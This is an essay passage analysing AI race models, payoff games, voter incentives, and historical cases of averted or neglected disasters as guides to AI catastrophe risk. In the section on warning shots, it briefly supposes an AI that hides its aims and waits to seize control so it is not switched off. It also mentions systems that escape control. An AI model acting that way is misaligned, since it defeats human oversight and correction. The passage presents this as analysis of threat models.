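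Ordinary impatience may be a bigger obstacle than the paradox. Growiec and Prettner cite a meta-analysis of experiments in which adults discounted the future by about 33% a year on average, whereas economists modelling whole economies typically use about 5%. Removing a 5% hazard is worth ten years of welfare at a 5% discount rate but less than five months at 33%, so an official as impatient as the average participant would have little reason to act. However, the experimental estimates vary enormously with context, and 33% is hard to believe as a measure of how much people value survival. It would make a person's entire future worth only three years of the present, which doesn't fit with how much people pay to reduce their own risk of dying.

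Impatience also weakens one of the reasons for building superintelligence. *The Economics of p(doom)* points out that a planner who discounts the future heavily cares less about later extinction, but also less about economic growth from AI, because the gains take years to build up. Impatience doesn't weaken an AI company's reason to build in the same way, because its customers pay this year.

### Why rivals might race when both want to go slowly

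*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

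A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it and 1 − e to each rival, while a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Armstrong and colleagues call e enmity, meaning how much the teams dislike losing to each other. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable it or anyone else is. A team that has chosen safety level s considers lowering it by a tiny amount. For each unit of safety it gives up, its chance of winning rises by 1/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e, since the AI has to work for the difference to matter. The cost is that the team might have won anyway, which has a probability of 1/n when there are n teams, and would now win with a more dangerous system. The team stops cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

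s × e / μ = 1 / n, so s = μ / (e × n)

When this formula gives more than 1, the team chooses complete safety. With two bitter rivals (e = 1) and μ = 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five such rivals, it is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the chance drops to 60% with five teams and to zero with two.

A large μ makes the race safer, because differences in skill then matter more than skimping on safety. Surprisingly, knowing more about the teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous. With two bitter rivals again and μ = 2, both choose complete safety if neither knows any team's capability, including its own. If each team knows only its own capability, the chance of disaster is 33%, because a team that knows it is weak takes risks to catch up. If both teams know everything, the chance is 42%, because the stronger team always wins but has to cut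 safety whenever its rival is close behind.

The teams in this model know how likely a disaster is and that it would hurt them as much as anyone. They still cut safety because each gets the whole benefit of moving ahead of the other.

A smaller game makes it easier to see what would have to change. Two players each choose to be careful or fast. Winning is worth 1, losing to a rival whose system works is worth 0.2, and a disaster is worth 0. There is a 5% chance of disaster if both are careful and a 20% chance if either is fast. A player who is fast while the other is careful wins 90% of the time. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning.

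If both are careful, each can expect a payoff of 0.95 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.57. The other payoffs are calculated the same way, with the first player's listed first.

| | Second player careful | Second player fast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **First player careful** | 0.57, 0.57 | 0.224, 0.736 |
| **First player fast** | 0.736, 0.224 | 0.48, 0.48 |

Each player does better by being fast, whatever the other does. So both are fast, each gets 0.48 instead of 0.57, and the chance of disaster is four times what it could have been. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which is how Jones described the AI companies' position.

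*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) applies a stronger version of this to countries. It measures a country's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Any country that pauses to make its systems safer then becomes less secure, so every country does the least safety work it can. But this measure leaves out disaster, so a government that judged its security this way would race towards certain extinction, provided it was ahead. Some governments may come close to thinking like this, because being dominated by a rival feels like a more immediate threat than losing control of a machine. Still, the paper assumes that governments have these priorities, and its conclusion follows almost directly from that assumption.

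### When care becomes stable

The dilemma in the two-player game disappears if haste is dangerous enough. If haste brings a 50% chance of disaster instead of 20%, a player who is fast while the other is careful gets 0.46, less than the 0.57 she would get by being careful too. So when both are careful, neither gains by switching. With the other numbers unchanged, this happens once the chance of disaster from haste exceeds 38%.

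It also disappears if losing isn't so bad. If the danger is again 20% but losing is worth 0.8, mutual care is worth 0.855 to each player, and breaking away from it only 0.784. Losing has to be worth at least 0.62 to remove the gain from breaking away.

The original value of 0.2 is somewhat doubtful because it makes losing the race nearly as bad as everyone dying. A general who expects the winner to conquer the loser might see it that way, but it is a strange view for an executive, who would still be alive and probably very rich if another company won. If she considered only her own interests and judged them correctly, losing should be worth well over 0.62 to her. So when she races despite a serious risk, she probably either doubts that the risk is serious or badly wants to be the one who wins.

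Mutual haste stays stable in both versions. When the chance of disaster is 50%, a player whose rival is fast gets 0.30 by being fast too and only 0.14 by being careful. The rival has already created the danger, so being careful would lose her the race without protecting anyone. In this situation, the argument that someone worse would build the AI anyway is correct. Mutual haste would become unstable only if a second fast player raised the chance of disaster from 50% to more than 77%.

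Players in this position need to trust each other. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma of this kind, in which both sides prefer mutual restraint and will hold back if they expect the other to. So neither side needs to be certain that the other will hold back. In the version with a 50% danger, a player should be careful if she is at least 59% sure that her rival will be. If losing is worth 0.8 in that version, she needs to be only 10% sure.

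But both players have to believe in the danger. Suppose one thinks haste brings a 50% chance of disaster and the other thinks 20%, with losing worth 0.2 again. The second player will be fast whatever the first does. The first knows this, so she will be fast as well, even though she thinks haste has a 50% chance of killing everyone. The more complacent player therefore determines how fast both go, and the other's clearer view of the danger makes no difference.

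Other games give different thresholds. In the two-strategy game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), haste is the only stable outcome below a risk of about 51.5%, care is the only one above 92.1%, and both are stable in between. These figures, like the 38% and 0.62 above, depend on invented payoffs, so none of them is an estimate of when real companies would stop.

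*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* adds the possibility that one country is ahead. Each of two countries either pauses or races, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The temptation to race is strongest when they are almost level. A country with a clear lead may be willing to pause, since it will probably win anyway and wants to avoid catastrophe. But the country behind may then see its only chance to overtake and race on alone, and this is the case in which the leader's pause is least useful. In the model, a pause is also easier when nobody is sure what it would take to build superintelligence, which fits Armstrong and colleagues' finding about ignorance. The paper is a preprint, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition, but anyone can check the mathematics.

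*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also disputes that racing is in a country's interest. It argues that the benefits of winning may be smaller than people think, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much rivalry might speed up AI development. The model follows three companies from the point at which AI can automate the engineering of AI systems to the point at which it surpasses human scientists in every field. This takes 18 months if the companies race. It would take 69 months if they had to follow a common rule set to give them the best joint result, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 4.1%.

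Gan also separates three reasons why companies hurry. They want their profits sooner, they bear only part of the danger that their speed creates, and they want to beat each other to the prize. If Gan is right, the first two reasons together account for less than a tenth of a company's reluctance to wait another month at racing speed, and rivalry accounts for the rest.

This result depends more on Gan's assumptions than it appears to. Gan assumed that racing companies put half their computing power into making models more capable, then set the strength of the contest to produce that share. The 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed comes from another group's scenario. If the chance is 25% instead, removing the contest closes 44% of the gap in danger between racing and the common rule, compared with 65% in the main case, when averaged over the order in which the causes are removed. Companies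 might also be hurrying because they don't believe in the danger, in which case the model would overstate the effect of rivalry.

### What voters reward

Governments could slow a race between companies, but their leaders have to win elections. To learn what American voters reward, Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in more than 3,000 counties. They looked at changes within each county so that they wouldn't mistake lasting differences between counties for effects of the spending.

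When the government spent more on relief after disasters, the president's party gained votes. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person added about 0.77 percentage points to its vote share in a county, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. The party made no detectable gain from extra spending on disaster preparation, such as flood defences.

Yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on disaster preparedness prevented about $7.37 of damage within one election cycle, and about $15 in total. From 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. They calculate that adding one dollar per person to preparedness, about $291 million, would have left the country some $4 billion better off. They acknowledge that the extra money might have a lower return than the average, since governments presumably fund the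 most urgent projects first. But the return would have to be far lower before the spending stopped being worthwhile.

Spending in the year before an election earned about as many votes as spending over three years, so the study doesn't show that voters are simply forgetful or in a hurry, though its title calls them myopic. Their votes depended on who received the money. They rewarded payments to individuals, such as farmers who had lost their crops, and ignored relief that helped everyone, such as clearing debris. Almost all preparedness spending is the kind that helps everyone.

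Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, think Healy and Malhotra misread the voters. In their survey of 2,932 Americans, 69% would put prevention before relief, and 20% would do the opposite. They also asked people to judge an imaginary governor who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for either prevention or relief. Spending on prevention helped the governor 3.3 times as much. Voters also approved 82% of state referendums on preventing natural disasters, compared with 75% of referendums in general.

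The two studies are compatible if voters like prevention but rarely hear about it. Survey respondents read exactly what the governor had done, whereas real voters see relief cheques after a flood but don't see the floods that levees prevent. Gilens and colleagues also cite research showing that state legislators wrongly think their constituents care more about relief than prevention. A politician who believes this won't advertise her work on prevention, so voters won't hear of it, and she will take the lack of reward as confirmation. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that voters don't reward prevention, because it is easy to support an imaginary governor's taxes, and there were only 11 referendums, some held just after a disaster.

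Prevention could be even harder for voters to see when the danger is AI. If inspectors quietly stop a company from releasing a system that would have escaped its control, the public may never know that anything was wrong. But a president who compensates the victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack will have grateful voters in every affected town. Relief would not compete with prevention if AI caused human extinction, because nobody would be left to compensate, but no voters would be left to punish whoever neglected prevention either.

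Making prevention visible would not be enough either. Healy and Malhotra mention airport security after the September 11 attacks. Everyone could see it, and politicians may have overdone it. A government that wanted credit for protecting people from AI might likewise prefer measures that look impressive to measures that address the hazard.

### Changing what pays

These incentives can be changed, and the two-player game gives a rough idea of what that would take. In the original version, a player gains 0.166 by being fast when the other is careful, and 0.256 by being fast when the other is fast. If being fast is always punished, a penalty above 0.166 makes mutual care stable, and one above 0.256 makes care the best choice whatever the other player does. If inspectors catch only half of the offenders, the penalties have to be twice as large, and the larger one would be about half the value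 of the prize.

Liability is one way to impose such a penalty, but it has to make companies pay before a disaster happens, for instance through fines for near misses or compulsory insurance that costs more for careless companies. Nobody can sue a company after human extinction, and even a smaller catastrophe could cost far more than the company owns.

The other approach is to make losing less painful. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that rivals could share technology, merge into joint projects or agree on common aims. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on their model to study a promise by AI companies to share any enormous profits with others. If the winner has to share, each company has less reason to take risks in order to be first.

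A shared standard should appeal even to selfish players, because each gets 0.57 if both are careful and 0.48 if both are fast. A company that is ahead will also care how much of its lead it keeps. Suppose the leader has an 80% chance of winning if both are fast, which gives it 0.672. It will accept a standard that makes both careful as long as it keeps at least a 63% chance of winning. If the standard lets its rival draw level, the leader gets only 0.57 and will prefer to race. So a standard that slows everyone by the same amount may be easier to agree on than a pause that lets the others catch up.

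In Gan's model, if one company voluntarily slows down, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the reduction in risk that a common rule would achieve. Requiring every company to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, without limiting speed, would lower the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 53.6%. Audits alone, such as those in the voluntary accord that American companies signed in September 2026, leave the companies as eager to win as before.

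Verification has to provide enough evidence of each side's restraint to justify the other's trust, but Armstrong and colleagues' results suggest that it shouldn't reveal too much about their progress. Inspectors could perhaps confirm that a rival is keeping to agreed limits without disclosing how capable its models are. But a lead is hard to hide when companies sell their models to the public, and, as Armstrong and colleagues admit, secrecy makes it harder to build trust.

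Growiec and Prettner recommend binding treaties for another reason: treaties build foresight into decisions that impatient people would otherwise make badly. Treaties and laws can also outlast the public concern that produced them. In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina, 30% of New Orleans residents put repairing the levees and other flood defences among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters named flood protection as their top concern. California's voters had approved $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control while Katrina was still on their minds, so the money didn't depend on their staying worried.

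Governments can commit to protective work and still fall behind schedule. After Hurricane Betsy struck New Orleans in 1965, the federal government began a programme to strengthen the city's levees and expected to finish it in 1978. Officials moved the date to 1991 and then to 2008, so the work was unfinished when Katrina struck in 2005.

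## The view that societies correct course in time

Those who expect humanity to protect itself from superintelligence think that people usually act once they see a disaster coming, and that examples like Hurricane Katrina have misled us about this. People remember the levees that failed in New Orleans, but hardly anyone can name a city that finished its flood defences in time, because no disaster followed.

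Stefan Schubert, who later led the experiments on how people judge extinction, calls this mistake sleepwalk bias. His *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016) argues that forecasters too often assume everyone else will sleepwalk into a disaster, and overlook how hard people will work to avoid it. Karl Marx, for instance, predicted that the ruling classes would fail to prevent a bloody revolution, but in much of Western Europe they gave workers the vote, legal unions and pensions.

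Schubert suggests two causes. It is easier to extend a trend into the future than to work out how people will respond to it, and people confuse predictions with warnings.

### Warnings and predictions

A warning describes what will happen if nobody acts on it, while a prediction also takes into account what people will do. Suppose an unregulated technology has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe, and regulation would cut that to 4%. If there is a 75% chance that governments will regulate it, the overall risk is 0.25 × 40% + 0.75 × 4% = 13%. Anyone who mistakes the 40% warning for a prediction will think the risk is about three times as large as it is.

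Thomas Malthus may be the most famous example of this confusion. As a commenter on Schubert's essay points out, he said the world would run out of food if the population grew without limit, which it didn't. People often leave out the condition and say his prediction was wrong.

A forecast can also change the risk it describes. In the same example, suppose the chance that governments regulate is always twice the risk that forecasters publish. If they publish 40%, governments have an 80% chance of regulating, so the true risk drops to about 11% and the forecasters look like alarmists. If they publish 11% next time, governments will probably do nothing, and the true risk rises to 32%. The only accurate forecast is 23%, because it gives governments a 46% chance of regulating, which leaves a risk of 23%.

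The accurate forecast leaves people in twice as much danger as the exaggerated one. This tempts anyone who cares more about survival than accuracy to present a warning as a prediction. Schubert thinks this may be why so many people predict disasters. But governments that notice the exaggeration may ignore the next warning.

*Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* recommends publishing conditional forecasts instead, which here would be 40% without regulation and 4% with it. Both numbers can be right whatever governments do, and officials can compare them to see how much regulation would reduce the risk. Conditional forecasts might also settle some arguments about AI, because two people who put the risk at 40% and 13% may agree about the technology and disagree only about how likely governments are to regulate it.

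Schubert says only that sleepwalk bias is one reason to think forecasts of disaster are too gloomy, and that other reasons might outweigh it. He explicitly rejects the stronger law proposed by the cartoonist Scott Adams, that humanity always finds a way to avoid a slow-moving disaster it can see coming. He adds that it would be dangerous to relax because of the bias, since optimistic predictions can also be self-defeating.

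His readers had no trouble finding disasters that people did sleepwalk into. In 1914, diplomats had more than a month to prevent a world war. The Titanic took over two and a half hours to sink, and the crew still launched lifeboats with empty seats. Schubert replied that he was talking about averages, and listed five conditions that make sleepwalking more likely:

- the catastrophe arrives too fast for people to react;
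- people can't easily tell whether it is coming;
- it isn't vivid enough to compete with more immediate concerns;
- people are in conflict, or each hopes that others will bear the cost;
- the problem is technically harder than it first seemed.

He gave the 2008 financial crisis as an example of the second condition, and artificial general intelligence as a possible one. An optimist about AI therefore has to show that AI resembles the disasters people averted, not just appeal to the average.

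### Four disasters that did not happen

To save memory, early programmers stored years as two digits, so many computers would have read 2000 as 1900. Programmers had known this for decades, but most organisations did nothing until the late 1990s. The U.S. Department of Commerce estimated that American firms and public agencies spent about $30 billion a year on the problem from 1997, and about $100 billion in all. When the date arrived, a few things went wrong. Some Medicare payments were late, some credit card companies billed customers twice, and a spy satellite system worked poorly for a while. In *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the U.S. Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem concluded that the danger had been real and the spending necessary.

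The economist John Quiggin disagrees, arguing in *The Y2K scare* (2005) that most of the spending, which came to hundreds of billions of dollars worldwide, was unproductive or misdirected. Some countries did very little and had few problems, and The Conversation mentions South Korea and Russia as the usual examples. Some of the evidence against the scare was available before 2000. Quiggin points out elsewhere that the consulting firm Gartner had suggested about 30% of failures would happen before then, as computers began to handle future dates, yet 1999 passed without a serious incident. The Senate committee itself reports that late in 1999 the predicted failure rate for chips built into machinery fell from 2–3% to 0.001%.

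The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) replies that poorer countries and Russia depended less on computers and were more used to coping when things broke. The Senate committee adds that countries that started late could copy repairs already worked out elsewhere, and that many simply turned their clocks back. These replies explain part of the difference, though the first hardly fits South Korea. According to Computerworld, the research firm IDC estimated that the world overspent by about $70 billion, which would be roughly a quarter of the $300 billion total given by The Conversation. If IDC was right, people responded to the actual hazard only just early enough and spent somewhat more than it required. That still favors the optimists, because the pessimists' theory predicts too little protection and people probably bought too much.

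The ozone layer is a better example because the danger was larger and countries had to cooperate. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, before anyone had found a clear loss of ozone. Progress then slowed until 1985, when British scientists reported a large hole in the ozone over Antarctica. Two years later, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

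Halving CFC production would not have been enough, but the Montreal Protocol provided for regular scientific reviews, which let governments tighten it in 1990 and again in 1992, when rich countries agreed to stop production by 1996. The EPA estimated that the original treaty would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring benefits worth over $3.5 trillion, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. DuPont, the largest producer, had fought regulation for years but came to support international limits in 1986, when it could expect to sell the substitutes. Cheating was also hard to hide. When someone started making a banned CFC again in the 2010s, scientists detected it in the air and traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions soon fell.

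Biologists acted even faster over recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. In July 1974, eleven scientists led by Paul Berg publicly asked their colleagues to put off certain experiments, such as inserting genes from tumour viruses into bacteria that can live in the human gut. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied. The following February, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made similar rules a condition of its funding in 1976, then relaxed them as evidence of safety accumulated.

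This is the only one of the four cases in which people stopped the research itself before it had hurt anyone. They gave up little, though, because the pause delayed only a few kinds of experiment for seven months, in a field with almost no commercial products. Most of the American scientists also depended on the same public funders. We also can't count the pause as a disaster averted, because the experiments turned out to be much safer than Berg had feared. The organisers of Asilomar left biological weapons off the agenda. In the same decade, the Soviet Union was secretly building a huge biological weapons programme that used the new techniques. It had signed a treaty banning such weapons, but the treaty included no inspections.

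Nuclear weapons are the hardest case to judge. The danger was obvious from 1945, but the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on international control in 1946 and then raced to build more weapons for decades. They agreed to their first important limits in 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, when they banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. Each side could detect those tests from a distance. Underground tests, a ban on which would have required inspectors, stayed legal. Later treaties limited missiles and warheads, and the world's stockpile fell from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to around 12,000. But New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026.

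Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but that may be due in large part to luck. By some accounts, the captain of a Soviet submarine wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban missile crisis, and an officer who happened to be aboard talked him out of it. One of Schubert's commenters also doubts that the Cold War is an example of people foreseeing a disaster and avoiding it, because it ended when the Soviet Union unexpectedly collapsed. Arms control probably reduced the danger, but it left enough weapons to kill hundreds of millions of people, and those weapons have to stay unused indefinitely.

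### Two warnings that people mostly failed to heed

Between 2003 and 2016, serious outbreaks of SARS, swine flu, MERS and Ebola reminded the world that a new disease could spread between countries. Governments responded to each with reviews and promises. They rewrote the international health rules after SARS, and after Ebola several helped to found a coalition to develop vaccines. But attention faded between outbreaks. In September 2019 an international monitoring board complained of a "cycle of panic and neglect", and Covid-19 appeared about three months later. The World Health Organization estimates that the pandemic caused about 15 million deaths in its first two years.

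Some governments had prepared for the wrong disease. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) describes how an influenza pandemic topped Britain's official list of risks from 2008 to 2020, but the country's plans did not anticipate a virus that people could spread without symptoms. A government that has planned carefully for an AI-assisted cyberattack might be just as poorly prepared for a system that nobody can switch off.

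Parts of the response to Covid went well. Scientists developed effective vaccines in under a year. After MERS killed 38 people in South Korea in 2015, the country changed its laws to let laboratories use new tests in an emergency, and it approved its first Covid test about two weeks after its first case. Countries that had suffered from an earlier outbreak seem to have learned more from it than other countries did. But the wider pattern continued after Covid. Countries didn't adopt a pandemic agreement until May 2025, and even then they postponed the rules for sharing dangerous pathogens and the vaccines made from them.

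Societies' clearest failure to respond early has been on greenhouse gases. Scientists had described the danger well by 1979, and governments promised in a 1992 treaty to act on it. Yet annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now about two-thirds higher than in 1990.

Optimists can point out that climate change would be worse if nobody had listened to the warnings. When countries adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, the United Nations expected their policies to lead to between 3 and 3.5 degrees of warming by 2100, and it now expects about 2.8. Solar power has become very cheap, partly because governments subsidised it when it was expensive. These responses have probably kept some of the gloomier forecasts from coming true, but they came too late to prevent serious harm. A late response matters less for climate change, where each extra tenth of a degree does some extra damage,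 than it would for a catastrophe that either happens or doesn't.

### What the successes had in common

Five features seem to have made protection easier, though no case except the ozone layer clearly had them all.

| Case | Early visible harm | Few actors | Affordable alternative | Compliance easy to check | Time to learn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Year-2000 fault | In tests | No | Yes | Yes, by each owner | Yes |
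| Ozone layer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recombinant DNA | No | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Nuclear arms | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |
| Pandemics | Yes | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| Greenhouse gases | Slowly | No | Only recently | Mostly | Yes |

People had time to learn in all six cases, so time alone isn't enough. Visible harm doesn't separate the successes from the failures very well either, since biologists paused before anyone had been hurt, while governments neglected pandemics that had already killed many people. The best explanation may be how much the people who had to provide protection stood to lose. A bank that repaired its computers kept the benefit for itself. DuPont could sell something else. Even the nuclear powers gave up little when they cut their arsenals, because each could still destroy the other with the weapons it kept. But for a long time, a country that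 cut its emissions paid the whole cost and shared the benefit with everyone.

Advanced AI fairly clearly has one of these features, since only a few companies can train the most capable models, and they depend on a few manufacturers for their chips. This concentration may not last, because training a model of any given ability gets cheaper every year, and some developers publish their models for anyone to copy.

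Whether there is an affordable alternative to superintelligence depends on what people want from it. If they mainly want new medicines, narrower systems might provide many of them at less risk. But a company or country that wants to be more capable than its rivals has no substitute, because it is trying to avoid having a weaker system. If there were proven, cheap methods for making superintelligence safe, companies might adopt them as readily as they adopted substitutes for CFCs.

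Compliance is harder to check than it was for CFCs. Inspectors can find a large data centre, but it's much harder to know what its computers are doing. In 2026 governments still lacked good tools for this, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) urges policymakers to start preparing them in case countries or companies later agree to slow down. It also warns that if AI systems take over the research that improves AI, people would have to make decisions about training and releasing ever more capable systems in extremely rapid succession. That could leave too little time for a process like the Montreal Protocol, which took thirteen years from the first warning and which governments spent another five correcting.

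Some people think society has already begun to respond. Schubert has said that there is an element of sleepwalk bias in the debate about AI risk. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, went further in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023), arguing that society would probably give AI something close to the attention it deserves. One of his main pieces of evidence was President Biden's new executive order on AI safety, which required companies to report on their most powerful models. President Trump revoked it less than fifteen months later. *GPS-Bench* (2026), which studies how AI governance fails, lists the revocation as an example of visibility without authority, along with rules that make companies report on their AI but give nobody the power to pause it. Barnett was right that governments would notice the danger early, but he put too much weight on one order that the next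 president could revoke.

### Rare disasters and final mistakes

Jonathan Wiener, a legal scholar, gives a reason to expect the worst risks to get the least protection. Societies can learn from experience to solve the "tragedy of the commons", in which people overuse something they share, such as a fishery. *The tragedy of the uncommons* (Wiener, 2016) describes the different problem of catastrophes so rare that people have no experience to learn from.

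Wiener gives three reasons why people neglect these catastrophes. First, people overlook risks when no example comes easily to mind. This is the reverse of the availability heuristic, and Sunstein and Zeckhauser call it unavailability bias in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*. Second, people become numb to huge numbers of victims, much as in scope neglect. Third, the threat of punishment doesn't deter anyone from causing a disaster that would also destroy the courts. Wiener concludes that the best case for taking precautions is our inability to learn from experience, rather than uncertainty as such.

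If Wiener is right, the six cases are a poor guide to superintelligence, because most of them were risks that people could experience a little at a time, the kind his theory says people can learn to manage. But some of the evidence doesn't fit his theory. He expects experts to worry more than the public about rare catastrophes, yet the Americans whom Coleman and colleagues surveyed gave extinction almost the same probability as specialists did. They did put it near the bottom of their priorities, which fits better. The biologists of 1974 don't fit at all, since they acted with no past accident to remember. They were a small group of experts who mostly knew each other, though, and it may take such a group to act on a danger nobody has seen.

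A related objection is that societies follow the wrong course for a while before they correct it. Governments set the wrong target for CFCs in 1987 and fixed it later. NIH's rules for recombinant DNA were too strict at first, and it relaxed them. If the first serious failure of a superintelligent system were permanent, nobody could correct the rules afterward. Experts dispute whether it would be permanent, but an optimist who relies on the historical record has to assume either that it wouldn't be or that people could learn what they need to know from weaker systems.

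The record may also be misleading because only survivors can compile it. If 1,000 planets each faced ten dangers, and each danger had a 10% chance of killing everyone on the planet, about 349 planets would survive. Historians on those planets would find that their people had escaped all ten dangers, and might conclude that their people were good at escaping. If the chance were 1% instead, about 904 planets would survive, and their historians would find the same record.

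Philosophers disagree about what the survivors should conclude. Suppose the survivors at first think both kinds of planet are equally likely. They could become more optimistic, reasoning that survival is 2.6 times as probable on the safer kind. Other philosophers would say that they can learn nothing from having survived, because they could never have observed their own extinction.

This puzzle matters for only a small part of the record. Neither bad computer code nor Covid could have killed every historian. Nuclear war might have, though that is doubtful, and we can study its near misses directly. People have survived and written about many terrible disasters, so we can at least compare how often warnings led to action when the stakes were lower.

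The more serious problem is that nobody has made that comparison properly. People on both sides pick examples that suit them. One of Schubert's commenters suggests collecting a representative sample of past warnings and checking how each turned out, but admits that this would be hard. Forgotten warnings would be difficult to find, and someone would have to decide whether each disaster that never happened was prevented or was never going to happen. Without such a sample, we can't work out from four successes and two failures how often societies correct course.

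### Whether smaller disasters would come first

Optimists can answer most of these objections if a warning shot comes first, meaning a harmful but survivable event that reveals a larger danger. It would give people a vivid example to remember and a mistake to learn from. The AI incidents of 2026 may turn out to be warning shots.

Suppose survivable accidents with AI are ten times as frequent as final ones, and that both happen at random. The chance that a survivable accident comes first is then 91%. But if it takes three accidents to persuade governments to act, the chance that all three come before a final one is only 75%. If the two kinds are equally frequent, these chances fall to 50% and 12.5%. So whether societies correct course in time depends heavily on how many warnings people need, as well as on the technology.

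The real order of events wouldn't be random, because weak systems come before strong ones. Weak systems can do less damage, which makes an early, survivable accident more likely. But a system clever enough to take control might predict that a failed attempt would get it switched off, and wait until it could succeed. In that case we might get many warnings about careless or badly designed AI and none about AI that hides its aims.

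People can also draw the wrong lesson from a warning shot. Engineers had found damage to the seals of the booster rockets on several space shuttle flights before Challenger broke apart in 1986. The shuttle had returned safely each time, and managers took this as evidence that the damage was tolerable. An AI company that shuts down a misbehaving system without much trouble could likewise become more confident that it can always do so.

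Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that warning shots won't slow a race to build AI as capable as people at all cognitive work, because they leave the prize for winning as large as before. Suppose a country believes that the first such system has a 20% chance of causing a disaster, whoever builds it. The country counts a disaster as a loss of 100 and winning the race safely as a gain of 10. If it wins, it can expect 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12. If its rival wins, it gets no prize and faces the same danger, so it can expect −20. The country would rather nobody built the system, but it is better off by 8 if it wins than if its rival does. If an accident then convinces everyone that the loss would be 1,000, the two numbers become −192 and −200, and the country is still better off by 8 if it wins.

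The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the rival will go ahead whatever the country does. If the rival might also stop, a warning shot can make a big difference. In the two-player game from the discussion of rivalry, care became stable once both players put the danger from haste above 38%. A frightening accident is one of the few things that could raise both estimates at once. After an accident, governments might also pass laws that they would never pass in a quiet year, such as Tan's proposals to make developers liable for the harm they cause and to make the winner share the prize.

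Societies would have to be ready, because public attention may not last long enough for them to start from nothing. The nuclear test ban followed the Cuban missile crisis so quickly partly because diplomats had been negotiating one since 1958.

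## The view that fear leads to bad choices

A frightening accident might push governments to act on AI, but some people worry most about how they would act. They think frightened people exaggerate a danger, adopt the first remedy they find and overlook the remedy's harm. Some of them doubt that superintelligence is very dangerous, while others think it is and that panic would increase the danger.

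### When people stop asking how likely it is

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, argued that people who feel a strong emotion focus on how bad an outcome would be and give little thought to its probability. His clearest evidence was an experiment that Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee published in 2001. They asked people how much they would pay to avoid taking part in a hypothetical study that carried some chance of either a $20 penalty or a short, painful but not dangerous electric shock. The table gives the median answers.

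| Outcome | 1% chance | 99% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

Someone who would pay $18 to avoid an almost certain loss should pay about 18 cents to avoid a 1% chance of it, but the typical answer was between five and six times that. The error was much larger for the shock. Someone who would pay $10 to avoid an almost certain shock should pay about ten cents to avoid a 1% chance of one, but the typical answer was seventy times that. This differs from the availability heuristic, which makes a vivid event seem more likely, because people here knew the probability and hardly used it.

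Sunstein's own experiment was less conclusive. He asked 83 law students how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Among students who read a plain description of the cancer, the average was $71 for the lower risk and $194 for a risk ten times higher. Among those who read a gruesome description, the averages were $133 and $241. The gruesome description seemed to make probability matter less, but the difference was not statistically significant.

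If people react to AI as they did to the shock, they will support a ban almost as strongly when the risk is 0.01% as when it is 10%. Public debate might not correct this. Sunstein cites research by Kip Viscusi in which people given two conflicting estimates of a risk leaned towards the more alarming one, whether it came from industry or from government. In other studies, discussing a tiny risk made people more concerned even when most of the discussion was reassuring.

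Probability neglect can also make people complacent, because they tend to treat a small enough risk as zero. When researchers told people that their chance of dying in a car accident was 0.00000025 per trip, 90% said they wouldn't wear a seat belt. Over 40,000 trips, the risk adds up to 1%. People could be similarly complacent about AI if a company described the risk of each model separately.

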